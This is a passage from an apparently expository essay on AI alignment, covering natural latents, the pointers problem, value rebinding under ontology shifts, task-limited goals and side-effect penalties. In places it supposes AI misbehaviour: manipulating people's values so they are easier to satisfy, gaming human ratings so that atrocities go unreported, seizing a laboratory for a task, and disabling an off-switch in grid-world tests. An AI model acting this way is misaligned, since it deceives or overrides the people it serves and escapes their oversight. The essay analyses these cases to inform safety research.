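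In the second example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, that is, whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because the flips are independent once she knows it. The first batch's median is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same one. The two medians are likely to differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which covers about 6% of the possibilities, and in those cases the median is close to a fair toss. The full calculation gives an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first median, given the second batch.

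Wentworth and Lorell count this error twice, once for each batch, and conclude that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. But the first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the two redundancy terms in the inequality is zero, and the bound tightens to 0.058 bits. Someone whose model contained only the bias could therefore recover Carol's concept of a "heads-favouring coin" almost perfectly.

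The bias itself carries over less completely. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* considers two people who each see a long run of rolls of the same die. However long the runs are, the second still adds about half a bit to what the first reveals about the bias, because doubling the data halves the variance of the estimate, and halving the variance always adds half a bit. The extra precision would rarely matter in practice. With a nearly fair coin, a thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.016, and two thousand to within about 0.011. Still, a rough concept can pass between agents with less loss than the precise quantity behind it, which is somewhat encouraging for everyday concepts, since they are mostly rough.

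### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't show that a natural latent exists for any particular concept, and even slight noise can destroy an exact one. In an example from *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, two people see the same fair coin toss, so they share one bit. If an unrelated toss replaces what one of them sees 1% of the time, their observations still share 0.955 bits in the statistical sense, but there is no longer anything informative that both can work out with certainty. In a noisy world, we therefore have to rely on approximate natural latents. *Natural Latents: The Math* leaves open which environments and agents produce many natural latents. According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, everyday concepts such as cars and trees are probably more complicated structures built from several natural latents.

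Concepts may also contain random noise of their own, but the theorem's redundancy condition requires a latent that the observations determine. Lorell (2026), in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, proved that whenever a noisy natural latent exists, so does one that is a function of the observations, with a total error at most 1,771 times as large. Others soon reduced the factor to 96. Even then, an error of 0.01 bits could grow to almost one bit, so the guarantee is useful only when the noisy latent's error is very small.

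A bigger gap is the assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that rough agreement is not enough. Its example is a communication channel that carries a million bits. Alice is almost sure that the channel works, so that the output copies the input. Bob is almost sure that it is broken and the output is random. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, which is tiny beside a million. Yet Alice's natural latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none. Another way of constructing latents is more stable under such changes, but the known bound on the remaining error grows with the number of variables.

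The example is contrived, and Alice and Bob do disagree about the channel, but ontology shifts often happen similarly. As a commenter on the post pointed out, a short paper reporting one decisive experiment contains very little information but can change how researchers divide up a whole system. Their concepts probably should change then. An agent with a goal defined in the old concepts would have to rebind it to the new ones without help from the theorem.

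A translation can exist and still be hard to find. The proof allows Bob's latent to be X₁ itself, so his "concept" could be just the raw data. Alice's concept is a function of that data, as the theorem requires, but computing the function would mean recognizing what her concept refers to from scratch. For an AI, this could be as hard as finding diamond in an arbitrary program.

Translating human concepts into an AI's own concepts does not give the AI a motive to act on them. The AI could model human concepts as facts about how humans think, and use them to predict what people will say, while its own goal refers to something else. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* notes that an AI's own goals would have to connect to the shared concepts.

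(A neighbouring theory might fill some of these gaps. Sam Eisenstat's condensation, which *Condensation* introduces, also asks how to choose latent variables, and *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* describes it as giving conditions for when two agents will and won't use the same ones.)

### Diamond, strawberries, persons and welfare

Wentworth and Lorell don't apply their conditions to the goals compared in this debate, so the conclusions about these four concepts are inferences from the theorem, not proved results.

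The concept of diamond does well. Let X₁ and X₂ be two chips of the same stone. Either chip is enough to identify the material by its hardness, density or crystal lattice, and even a one-carat diamond repeats the same arrangement over about 10²² atoms. The chips also share other properties, such as their isotope mix and, before they were cut apart, the orientation of the lattice. "Diamond" therefore doesn't explain everything they share, but it doesn't need to, because only the other agent's latent has to mediate between the chips.

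The *amount* of diamond in the universe is different, because one region reveals little about how much there is in the next. A diamond maximizer would have to identify the material first and then count it. The isotope problem also remains. As long as every diamond has the natural mix of isotopes, "diamond" and "diamond with the natural mix" are always present together, so they contain the same information and the theorem can't separate them. They stop referring to the same things when someone makes diamond from nearly pure carbon-12, as manufacturers now can.

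Strawberries are harder, because you can't tell from a single atom that it belongs to one. A reader of *Natural Latents: The Concepts* raised this objection about dogs: an atom in a given state could just as well be part of a cat or an elephant. Larger pieces are easier to identify, as are pieces that contain DNA. The reply conceded that strict redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday concepts and that the right one was still under investigation. For the general concept of a dog, the post compares large random groups of dogs, because any one dog might have three legs, but a thousand dogs will show that the usual number is four. Strawberries should pass both kinds of test, but the leaves have the same DNA as the fruit, so DNA can identify the plant, and identifying the fruit takes something else, such as shape or taste.

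In ordinary life, "person" is probably at least as redundant a concept as "strawberry". A face, a voice or a short conversation is usually enough to recognize a person, and often to tell which one. But the only persons people have met are human. A commenter on the same post described someone who has seen only fir trees. Their concept of a tree would include everything firs have in common, so it would fail to match an acacia. "Person" could fail in the same way if something nonhuman ever has a claim to be one.

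Welfare is only partly redundant across different kinds of observation. Starvation shows in a person's weight, blood chemistry, behaviour and own account of how they feel. Whether their life is going well by their own standards may show only in what they say, and sometimes not even in that. If X₁ is what someone tells a friend and X₂ is what a doctor measures, anything that shows in only one of them isn't redundant across the two.

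Physical properties vary just as much:

| | Many parts of the world reveal it | Few parts of the world reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | What a large crystal is made of | Whether the crystal has an odd number of atoms |
| Human-value | Whether someone is starving | Whether someone secretly regrets their career |

The odd-or-even property has an exact definition, but someone who had counted every atom in one half of the crystal would usually still have a full bit of uncertainty about the answer. So an exact physical definition doesn't make a property redundant, and redundancy doesn't separate physical objectives from human-value ones.

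It is less clear that redundancy decides which concepts survive, since a property can survive without it. The question of whether a crystal has an odd number of atoms still made sense after Rutherford discovered the nucleus, because each atom turned out to have exactly one nucleus. Redundancy guarantees that a concept can be translated into any model that explains the connection between the parts, but some new models happen to preserve many non-redundant properties as well.

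Mass is a stronger counterexample, because it was redundant and still split into two concepts. Newtonians got consistent values from balances, collisions and orbits, and either successor would have worked under the conditions they had observed. The theorem guarantees nothing once an agent goes beyond the observations on which the two models agree. A maximizer would tend to go beyond them, and it could also change the world so that signs that used to go together no longer do, as manufacturing cubic zirconia made sparkle weaker evidence of diamond.

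Human values have a worse version of the same problem. Another commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* noted that even if "good" is a natural abstraction, so is "seems good but is actually bad", and someone would have to separate the two inside a learned model. The commenter suspected that this would be easy for diamond and much harder for human values. That seems right to me, given the tests available for each. A buyer who doubts a stone can scratch it, weigh it or measure how well it conducts heat, and faking one of these results doesn't fake the others. There are fewer independent checks on whether someone's life is going well, and an agent with enough influence over that person could distort most of them at once.

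## What happens to human values when the world turns out to be made differently?

People infer a friend's happiness from signs such as a smile or a cheerful voice, so happiness is a latent variable in their world model. Much of what people value is like this, including the welfare of strangers they will never meet. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth argued that this makes it hard even to say what it would mean for an AI to satisfy human values, because a latent variable in people's world model may not correspond to anything in a better one.

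### The pointers problem

Wentworth models a person as an agent whose picture of the world is a network of causes and effects. The person picks the action with the highest expected utility, E[u(X)], where X is all the variables in the network. A few of these variables are raw sense data, and the rest are things like trees, cars, atoms and other people's feelings. The person never has to calculate u in full, because choosing between two actions only requires knowing how each would change it. This is how someone can value the happiness of a person they have never thought about.

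An AI built to help this person could try to raise the person's own estimate of how well things are going. Wentworth gives an example of how this fails. An AI shows people pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. Some worlds contain a genocide in a distant country, but people mark a world down only if they notice mass graves in the pictures, so the AI learns that people prefer unreported genocides to reported ones.

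So the AI should aim at the real state of the world, but then the things people care about have to exist. Suppose someone wants ghosts to be happy, and wouldn't be satisfied with just believing that they are. If there are no ghosts, nothing in an accurate world model corresponds to the variable the person cares about. The AI could adopt the person's model, ghosts included, but it would then predict badly wherever that model is wrong. If it keeps its own model, the person's utility function is missing an input. The pointers problem is to find out what, if anything, the variables in one world model correspond to in the world or in another model. Wentworth describes an ontology mismatch between a person and an AI, but a single agent that replaces its own model has to answer the same question when it rebinds its goal.

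Physical goals face these problems too. The amount of diamond in the universe is a latent variable, and Wentworth says the difficult part is pointing to what is valued, whatever the values are. But the designer of a physical goal can choose its terms and avoid any that look doubtful, as a chemist today would avoid "phlogiston". An AI that serves human values has to work with the terms in which people already care about things, even if some variables in their world models correspond to nothing in the world.

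It is hard to say how many such variables there are. Wentworth expects many concepts to carry over, since even an alien could notice that trees form a repeating pattern and that examining one tree helps to predict the next. However, *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a June 2026 post, points out that the later work on natural latents mostly uses examples such as gases, dogs and trees, and very rarely "friendship" or "goodness". The post's own starting list of test concepts has only two that are far removed from physical states, monogamy and consciousness. Alignment research more broadly has a similar gap. Most of the 94 value alignment papers examined in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) don't define values and rely heavily on "preferences" as a stand-in. Without a definition of values, it is difficult to test whether they survive an ontology shift.

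### Learning that there are no ghosts

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, thought the ghost example was too easy, because if there are no ghosts, none are unhappy and the AI has nothing to do. In Demski's 2021 follow-up, also called *The Pointers Problem*, nearly everyone in a community tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and they explain the importance of honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives in terms of what the ghosts want. Someone in the community then learns that ghosts don't exist.

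Demski describes three possible reactions. The person might drop the explanation and keep the values, so that lying is still wrong. They might drop every value they had explained by ghosts, which would leave things like physical pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or they might be more selective and try to work out which values they would have come to hold anyway.

A proposal by the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx helps to show how far apart these reactions are. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that people value many things because of what they expect those things to lead to. Someone who wants a flu vaccination usually wants it in order to avoid flu. The value V of an outcome o is then its value for its own sake, r(o), plus a term for each further outcome x that it makes more or less likely. With a little rearranging, the formula is

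V(o) = r(o) + Σₓ [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a member of Demski's community values honesty at 1 for its own sake. Contented ancestors are worth 10 more to them than discontented ones, and they think being honest raises the chance of contented ancestors by 0.6, which adds 6. Keeping their friends' trust is worth 6, and honesty raises the chance of that by 0.5, which adds 3. Honesty is therefore worth 10 in total, or 4 once the ghosts are gone. Demski's first reaction would keep its value at 10, the second would cut it to 0, and the third might leave it near 4.

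This makes a lot of human values look fairly robust. The value people place on something as a means adjusts automatically when their beliefs change, so only the things they value for their own sake need rebinding. But the formula doesn't show whether the remaining 1 is independent of the ghosts. Perhaps the person values honesty for its own sake only because their parents, who believed in ghosts, taught them to. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what an AI should do about values that rest on false beliefs, such as a wish to smoke that depends on believing smoking is harmless.

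If an AI understood the person well enough, it could predict which reaction they would have. But Demski points out that the person might not trust their own reaction. They might think they need to be wiser or have more time before they can say what matters in a world without ghosts. In that case, the AI couldn't learn what they value just by correctly predicting their first reaction.

One reader replied that minds like this are rare. People who protect their families mostly do so without consulting any belief about ghosts, so the motive would outlast the belief. That is plausible for family loyalty, but perhaps less so for values people learn as explicit rules.

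People who start with nearly the same values can also end up with very different ones. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes two people who both object to coercion and who come to see their own minds as collections of parts that put pressure on one another. They then have to decide whether it is coercion when one part makes the others feel guilty. One decides that only coercing other people is wrong, while the other decides that inner coercion is wrong too and starts to loosen morality's hold on the rest of their mind. Neither has made a factual mistake, so better information wouldn't bring them back into agreement.

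The meaning of value terms can shift even without any discovery about what the world consists of. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that AI systems change what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean through their wide use. For instance, when millions of people generate text with AI, whether a person wrote something becomes an ethical question, which it hardly was when developers trained the values in. One could object that honesty is still the same concept and only its applications are new. Either way, someone has to decide a question that the training didn't cover. Wide use of AI doesn't change the meaning of a physical specification such as "carbon bonded to four carbons".

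### When edge cases become moral questions

Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison between carbon-14 and chimpanzees shows why such rulings are hard to avoid. A diamond maximizer could know all the physics of carbon-13 and carbon-14 and still not know whether either isotope counts.

Something similar happens when people who care about persons learn that minds have parts. Chimpanzees have brains built much like human ones, show empathy, and can plan how to reach a goal, but they have a smaller frontal cortex and lack recursive language, which allows phrases to be nested without limit. Someone could know every relevant fact about chimpanzees and still have to decide how much to care about them. If an AI redefines "person" in terms of brain areas and capacities, the new definition will include or exclude chimpanzees, whether or not anyone intended it to.

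Yudkowsky calls the two cases exactly analogous, and they do have the same structure, but the consequences of getting them wrong are very different. About one carbon atom in a trillion in the atmosphere is carbon-14. If a maximizer made diamond from atmospheric carbon and ruled that carbon-14 didn't count, its total would fall by about five parts in a trillion, since each excluded atom's four neighbours would stop counting too. The ruling on chimpanzees affects whether it is acceptable to experiment on them, and the test used to decide it will also apply to other cases. Requiring recursive language would exclude newborn babies, while requiring only planning and empathy may include quite a few other animals.

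Still, ruling on which carbon isotopes count as diamond is easy mainly because people rarely want anything from diamond that depends on its isotopes. An engineer who uses diamond to cool electronics might insist on nearly pure carbon-12, which conducts heat about 50% better than the natural mix at room temperature. For that engineer there is a right ruling, and it depends on what the diamond is for, which the definition doesn't mention.

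A seemingly minor ruling about human values could also prove disastrous once a capable agent acts on it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) studies this risk in three simplified settings and derives the conditions under which an agent with catastrophic values can get through an imperfect alignment procedure. These conditions depend on the true values as well as the procedure's accuracy, which suggests that some errors are survivable.

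Edge cases are also only part of the problem. Some cases can stay clear when the ontology changes. Learning that brains are made of cells, for example, did not make people doubt that their neighbours were people. Yudkowsky suggested separating the task of carrying over the clear cases, such as carbon-12 for a diamond goal, from that of spotting the doubtful ones and asking about them. If an agent could do both, a value goal would raise harder questions than a diamond goal, but its clear cases might carry over just as well.

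### Rescuing the utility function

People kept caring about each other after learning that human bodies consist of atoms. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky argues that they were right to. The article's main example is an imaginary species that values warmth for its own sake, whether or not anyone feels it. Scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Picturing fast particles doesn't give anyone a pleasant feeling of warmth, so some members of the species conclude that heat was never real and that nothing they valued exists.

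Yudkowsky replies that this conclusion mixes the fact that heat consists of moving particles with the value judgement that only heat without parts is worth having, which no experiment showed. The feeling is missing because emotions respond to the mind's built-in picture of the world, not to pictures learned from physics. Yudkowsky therefore proposes a default rule that if X turns out to consist of Y, we should value Y as we valued X. Under this rule, warm water is as good as it ever was. The rule is meant for things that people really value and find hard to fit into a physical world, such as happiness, moral responsibility and the idea that some acts are right.

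Yudkowsky concedes that an agent can be consistent without following this rule, and compares three agents. A confused agent has feelings about warmth and a new theory of heat, and wants to resolve the tension between them. A second agent has erased its feelings about warmth. A third values disordered motion just as it used to value warmth. The second and third agents are both consistent, and neither wants to become the other, so coherence alone doesn't determine which one the confused agent should become. Yudkowsky can only appeal to the confused agent's existing intuitions, and ask whether it makes much sense to end up valuing nothing.

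This concession matters for AI because a diamond agent that gives a score of zero to any universe without indivisible carbon is already in a consistent state. An argument for rescuing its goal would have no inconsistency to appeal to. Humans start out confused and, as Yudkowsky notes, can't rewrite their own emotions, so a person who has talked themselves out of valuing anything may still come to value things again. An AI that edits itself might not get that chance. The rescue works for humans because they have more than a utility function, and an AI would have to be built with something similar.

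Rescuing a value is sometimes less straightforward than it was for heat. If the species had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers along with the heat of fires, it would discover that the word referred to two unrelated things, as happened with jade. By default it would keep valuing both, but the discovery might reasonably change how it felt about peppers.

In other cases the old theory is part of what people valued. Suppose the species had believed that heat was a fluid, caloric, and had come to think that the fluid was what mattered. Yudkowsky suggests going back to the feelings people had before they adopted the theory and attaching those to the new picture, rather than looking for the nearest thing to a fluid in modern physics, perhaps electricity. Someone who thought that "good" meant "what God commands" and then stopped believing in God could do the same, instead of looking for the most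 godlike thing. This approach is close to Demski's selective reaction to the missing ghosts.

But going back too far would discard a lot. Yudkowsky notes that babies don't believe all sapient beings should have rights, and that Christian ideas about souls played a part in the movement against slavery. A method that discarded every conclusion with a false belief in its history might discard the belief in rights for all sapient beings. The article lists several rules for deciding which explicit moral beliefs to keep but doesn't choose between them.

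History is also less reassuring than it looks because, as Wei Dai pointed out, people never really restated their values in terms of new physics. They kept their everyday model of selves, other people and objects, and used physics only for particular purposes. The reference page on LessWrong gives a believer's loss of faith as a clear human example of an ontological crisis, but Dai thought this a mild case at most, since a world of gods, people and matter is not so different from a world of people and matter. An AI that reasoned entirely in terms of particles would face a much larger change than any that humans have come through.

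Another contributor to these discussions objected that people decide afterwards which of their old values were the "true" ones, so they will naturally find that the true ones survived. *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016), a blog essay, treats this looseness in human values as an advantage because it lets people get through changes that would break a precise utility function. That may be so, but a goal that can fit any outcome gives little guidance about which outcome to bring about.

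### Are value concepts indifferent to what things are made of?

If value concepts are defined by function, they should survive a change in physics, because something will still perform the same function under the new physics. A heart, for example, is whatever pumps an animal's blood, so an artificial heart counts as one even though it has no muscle. Similarly, a friend is somebody who helps, confides and can be relied on, whether people are made of atoms or quantum fields.

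David Chalmers, in *Précis of Reality+* (2024), applies this idea to an extreme ontology shift, the discovery that the world is a computer simulation. He argues that ordinary beliefs would mostly still be true. Tables and trees would exist as digital objects, and life in a simulation could be about as valuable as life outside one. People have already been through a similar shift with colour. They once took it to be a simple quality on the surface of objects, and Chalmers thinks they now identify it by the role it plays.

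However, Chalmers's example of a functional concept is the photon. "Photons are whatever play the photon role", so in a simulation photons are digital entities. A programmer could define diamond in the same way, as whatever plays diamond's causal role in the world, and the definition would survive the same discovery. Physical objectives can therefore be functional too. The standard diamond goal isn't, because it happens to specify a composition rather than a role.

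It isn't clear that all value concepts are functional, either. Chalmers holds that a being must be conscious to matter morally, so a philosophical zombie, which would behave like a person without having any experiences, wouldn't matter. He thinks AI systems and simulated people can be conscious, so what they are made of doesn't rule them out. But an AI that used only behaviour to identify persons could still misjudge which of them matter. Some philosophers, called illusionists, argue that consciousness as people ordinarily understand it doesn't exist. If they are right, anyone whose concern for others rests on that understanding is in the position of Demski's ghost believers, though with more at stake.

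### Letting people decide how to revise their concepts

Many psychologists think that depression is a set of problems that keep one another going, rather than a single hidden condition with a set of symptoms. Demski uses this to show how an AI could help with something its own model doesn't contain. In the example, people can only think of depression as one thing, while the AI models all the linked problems and has no variable for depression. The AI shouldn't try to convince people that they have been cured, and it shouldn't go back to their cruder model, because that would make it worse at treating them.

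Wentworth proposes translating between the two models as faithfully as possible. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, and that an AI should then recognize this instead of using the least bad one. Demski's alternative is for the AI to use models that people would trust over their own. For example, people could come to think that the AI's estimates of depression are closer to the truth than theirs, as they might trust a psychiatrist who had transformed the field. The standard has to be the truth as people understand it, because an AI that only had to agree with people's estimates could succeed by misleading them.

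In the discussion under Wentworth's post, Demski went further, arguing that researchers shouldn't impose a solution from outside at all, because people have their own preferences about how to handle a concept that turns out to match nothing. People revise their concepts all the time, and an AI could learn which ways of revising them they endorse, rather than how they actually react. For the ghost believers, it would try to learn what they regard as good and bad reasoning about a world without ghosts.

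Wentworth agreed that the best solution would need something like this, but disagreed that there is probably no general way to match up two world models. Ghosts have no match, so a good method would report an error for them. If natural abstractions work as Wentworth expects, such errors should be fairly rare. The method would handle trees and people, and the AI would need people's views about revision mainly for the things the method couldn't match.

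That division of labour looks sensible for ghosts, but it is harder to apply to chimpanzees. "Person" has several matches in a model of brains and capacities, which agree about adult humans but disagree about chimpanzees. A method that only checked for a missing match wouldn't report an error, and might return one of these definitions without indicating any doubt. To be safe, it would also have to report an error whenever several matches fitted about equally well, which would probably make errors much more common than Wentworth hopes.

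Asking people what they endorse also has a weakness, because an AI can influence their answers. Demski warns that an AI still uncertain about human values may have an incentive to change them into something easier to satisfy. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) calls for models of value that distinguish changes someone would endorse after further thought from those caused by pressure or manipulation, and suggests basing these models on philosophical accounts of moral learning. This distinction is particularly difficult to make during an ontology shift, because someone who has just lost the concepts they used to justify their values needs help to rebuild them, and a helpful explanation of the new world can be hard to tell from a persuasive one.

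### Does a value goal have an advantage here?

A goal of doing what people would endorse has at least one advantage over a bare physical definition, such as the usual definition of diamond. When a term turns out to cover more than one thing, the goal, unlike the definition, provides a way to decide which of them should count, because people have views about that.

Consulting people helps only if the AI can still find them after the shift, as with an agent that asks its programmers. In some cases the procedure is also circular. If software copies of human minds came to exist, people would have to decide whether the copies were persons. An AI that consulted all persons would need to know whether to include the copies before it could ask, and if there were a billion of them, the answer might depend entirely on that choice. Deciding which isotopes count as carbon isn't circular in this way, because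 the people consulted are not the things being classified.

A physical goal can also use the same resource. A reviewer of Wentworth's post sketched one way to build revision into a goal. The goal refers to a deliberately loose model of the world, and every detailed theory the agent considers comes with a map back to that model, so learning new physics never leaves the goal without an input. The sketch doesn't require the goal to be about people. More simply, a designer could ask for diamond and add that the AI should resolve any doubt about what counts as diamond as the people who asked for it would endorse. The goal would no longer be purely physical, and it would fail if the AI misjudged what those people would endorse. But the AI would only need to understand what they wanted from the diamond, which is much less than everything they value.

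## Does limiting the goal to a small task avoid the problem?

Another way to depend less on human values is to give the AI a smaller goal. Researchers usually contrast a task-directed AGI, which does limited jobs for its users, with an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own. In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where Yudkowsky works, made task-directed AGI part of its strategy. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, quoted the plan in the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). Under this plan, the first developers of AGI would give it as few capabilities as they could, use it for a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks, and leave questions about the best long-run future for later.

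### Why might a task be safer?

Users can answer questions before and during a task, which helps with ontology shift if the agent notices the ambiguity and can still identify its users. An agent with an open-ended goal could ask questions too, but a user waiting for one particular diamond usually knows what it is for, which makes the questions easier to answer.

Developers can also limit the AI's power to what the task requires, which makes ontology shifts less likely. For example, an AI that sorts email will probably never revise its theory of protons. But harder tasks require more power, so developers can limit it less.

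A small task mainly limits the agent's scope, because an agent that has finished has no further use for money or materials. It also helps with rebinding. An agent that had to give a steel ball as much mass as possible could exploit the two meanings of "mass" by accelerating the ball. An agent that has to make a one-kilogram ball has no reason to accelerate it, and the two meanings agree for a ball at rest. A modest target tends to keep the agent within the conditions where an old term still has one clear meaning. But an agent that maximizes its probability of success may never finish, because it can always check the result again or post another guard, so developers would have to limit its effort as well as its target.

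A safe way of doing one job may also be simpler to describe than everything people value. Describing how to cure cancer without killing the patients is hard, but the description might not need to cover most of ethics. This only makes the goal easier to state, and it would be equally true if the agent's ontology never changed.

All of these advantages apply equally to getting John Smith healthy by Friday, so they give no support to physical goals as such.

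### Two strawberries on a plate

Bensinger's example of a task is to put two strawberries on a particular plate, identical at the cellular level but not the molecular level. This is harder than it sounds because no two natural strawberries match cell for cell, so the AI would have to invent a way to build living tissue to specification. Bensinger thinks this is about as difficult as the tasks the first AGI would need to do to stop later ones from destroying the world, and uses "strawberry alignment" to mean the ability to get such a task done safely.

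Much of the request translates into physical terms. The plate has a position, and a strawberry is "on" it if the plate supports its weight. "Identical" needs a rule that pairs each cell in one strawberry with a cell of the same type in the other, and a tolerance for how far their positions may differ. It also needs a time for the comparison, because living cells change and the two fruits will immediately start to diverge. "Strawberry" needs a definition too. It should include a minimum size, because the easiest pair to match would be the smallest that qualified, perhaps two unripe fruits the size of a pinhead. It should also cover fruit that never grew on a plant. Even with a definition, the AI has the separate problem of finding what fits it in its model of physics.

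The wording should help the goal survive an ontology shift. The concept of a cell should survive a change in fundamental physics about as well as the concept of a strawberry, and since the molecules may differ, nobody has to decide whether a difference in isotopes matters. The goal is physical and probably fairly robust, but partly because it avoids the most precise description physics offers.

However, nobody wants the strawberries at any price. An AI could get them by seizing a laboratory, or by locking up anyone who might move the plate. The full request is therefore for two strawberries "without undesirable side effects", and no branch of physics or biology defines "undesirable". The phrase covers damage to anything people care about, including things that nobody would think to mention. (For this reason Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, suspects that people's preferences may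 be the easier target.)

### A rescue defined by distance

An older thought experiment, from Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), shows what can happen without that phrase. Someone in a wheelchair is outside a burning building, and their mother is trapped inside. They have a device called an Outcome Pump, which restarts time whenever the outcome it is set for doesn't occur. It can't take instructions in English, but it can scan its surroundings and match a photograph. The user selects the mother's body in a photo and sets the pump to favour outcomes in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air.

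If the user also rules out any outcome that scatters the building over a wide area, the user's mother could still fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. Each new condition leaves other bad outcomes possible, and Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

The story contains no ontology shift. The pump identifies the right woman and measures her distance correctly from start to finish, and it could go on doing so under any new theory of matter. Its user described the wrong thing. A physical goal can therefore be completely robust to changes in ontology and still kill the person it should have saved. (In a note from 2024, Yudkowsky stressed that the essay is about how complex human values are and makes no claim that an AI couldn't understand them.)

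A greater distance always satisfies the wish better, so the wish isn't quite a small task, and this matters more than the essay suggests. The pump makes an outcome's final probability proportional to its ordinary probability multiplied by the chance that the pump lets it stand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that firefighters would normally get the mother out one time in ten, and that an explosion would throw her out one time in a million. If the user asks only for her to be outside, and the pump is equally likely to let any such outcome stand, a rescue remains 100,000 times as likely as an explosion. But if the pump is a billion times as likely to let the explosion stand, because the explosion carries her further, the explosion becomes 10,000 times as likely as a rescue.

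Here a bounded goal avoids the disaster without mentioning values, but only because rescues are common. If the fire station is far away and the chance of a rescue is only one in 10,000, while the chance of a fatal fall from a window is one in 100, the user will almost certainly get the fall. An AI that plans is also less predictable than the pump, because it can choose a method that would hardly ever happen by chance.

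### Can anyone define side effects without using values?

If someone could write down "don't change much else" in neutral terms, a physical task could stay physical. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed giving the AI the utility function

U = u − μR

Here u is the score for the task, R measures the AI's impact on the world, and μ is the weight given to that impact. Because u has an upper limit, a huge success can't offset a huge impact. To calculate R, the AI compares the world it expects with the world as it would be if nobody had managed to turn it on.

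The comparison uses millions or billions of assorted variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. For each possible combination of values, the AI calculates its probability in both cases, and in one version, R is the largest difference between the two probabilities. This helps in an ontology shift because the variables don't have to keep their meaning. "Closing figures" can be defined as the signal on a certain wire. If the stock exchange disappears, the wire will carry something else or nothing, and the AI can still compare the two cases. The method only requires that it be hard to take over the world without disturbing the variables.

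But readings of this kind also have the thermometer problem. A powerful enough AI could hold all of them steady while changing everything else. Armstrong and Levinstein accept this, and hope that the penalty would stop the AI before it gained that much control. R can also miss large changes because it counts only the largest difference in probability. Suppose the future without the AI is equally likely to be any of a billion combinations, and the future with it is equally likely to be any of a different billion. Everything has changed, but R is only one in a billion. A measure that added up the differences would catch this case.

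There may also be no setting of μ at which the AI does something helpful and still has a low impact, because news that it had done anything at all might influence economic policy or later AI research. People want the AI to avoid important impacts, such as eliminating humanity, rather than trivial ones, such as moving the US president's atoms slightly to the left. One of the paper's other measures tests importance against a large set of utility functions, but this set should include approximations of the ones humans have, which brings back information about values.

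### Measuring what the agent can no longer reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured impact by the options that an action destroys. Let s be the current state of the world and s′ a baseline state for comparison. R(s; x) is now the reachability of state x from s, which in the simplest version is 1 if the agent could ever get there and 0 if it couldn't. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all N states x:

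d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Suppose a world contains only a vase, which is either intact or broken. The agent can reach both states from the intact state but only one from the broken state, so the penalty for breaking the vase is 1/2. With a hundred vases, the penalty would still be 1/2 for breaking one, and it would be almost 1 for breaking all of them. An earlier measure, which was based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, gave the full penalty of 1 in both cases.

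The measure seems free of values, but it depends heavily on how the agent's model divides up the world. Imagine that the agent learns to distinguish nine arrangements of the broken pieces, and can turn any of them into any other. There are now ten states and breaking the vase makes only one of them unreachable, so the penalty falls to 1/10. This calculation, which isn't in the paper, gives the following results:

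| Broken arrangements in the model | Relative reachability penalty | Average loss for a random goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

A more detailed world model could nearly eliminate the penalty for breaking a vase, even though the vase and its owner haven't changed. An impact penalty, like a goal, can need rebinding to the new model. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that matter most, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. That would preserve the penalty for breaking the vase, but only by giving the agent information about what people value.

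The last column of the table covers a related method, attainable utility preservation, from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019). The method gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random, and penalizes any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them, compared with doing nothing. In the table, a random goal assigns each state a reward between 0 and 1, and the loss is the average drop in the best reward the agent can reach and keep. When there are many broken arrangements, one of them is nearly always about as good as the intact vase, so the loss shrinks even faster than the reachability penalty.

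Random goals worked well in small worlds. Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in five grid worlds where the agent could, for instance, get a crate permanently stuck in a corner, bump into a person or disable its own off-switch. An ordinary agent caused damage in three of them. The full version of the method, with a perfect model of the environment and 30 random goals, got the best result in all five. In one series of tests, five random goals were enough. However, the grid worlds had few states, so the agent could hardly lose an option without changing its ability to achieve the random goals. For harder environments, the paper suggests using goals related to the task, such as handling vases, which someone has to choose.

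Both methods also need a baseline, and each choice leads to different behaviour:

| The agent compares the world with... | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| how it was at the start | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it |
| how it would be if the agent had never acted | The agent saves a vase from a conveyor belt, collects its reward, and puts the vase back to break |
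| how it would be without the agent's latest action | A self-driving car can spill coffee without a penalty, since doing nothing on a winding road means a crash anyway |

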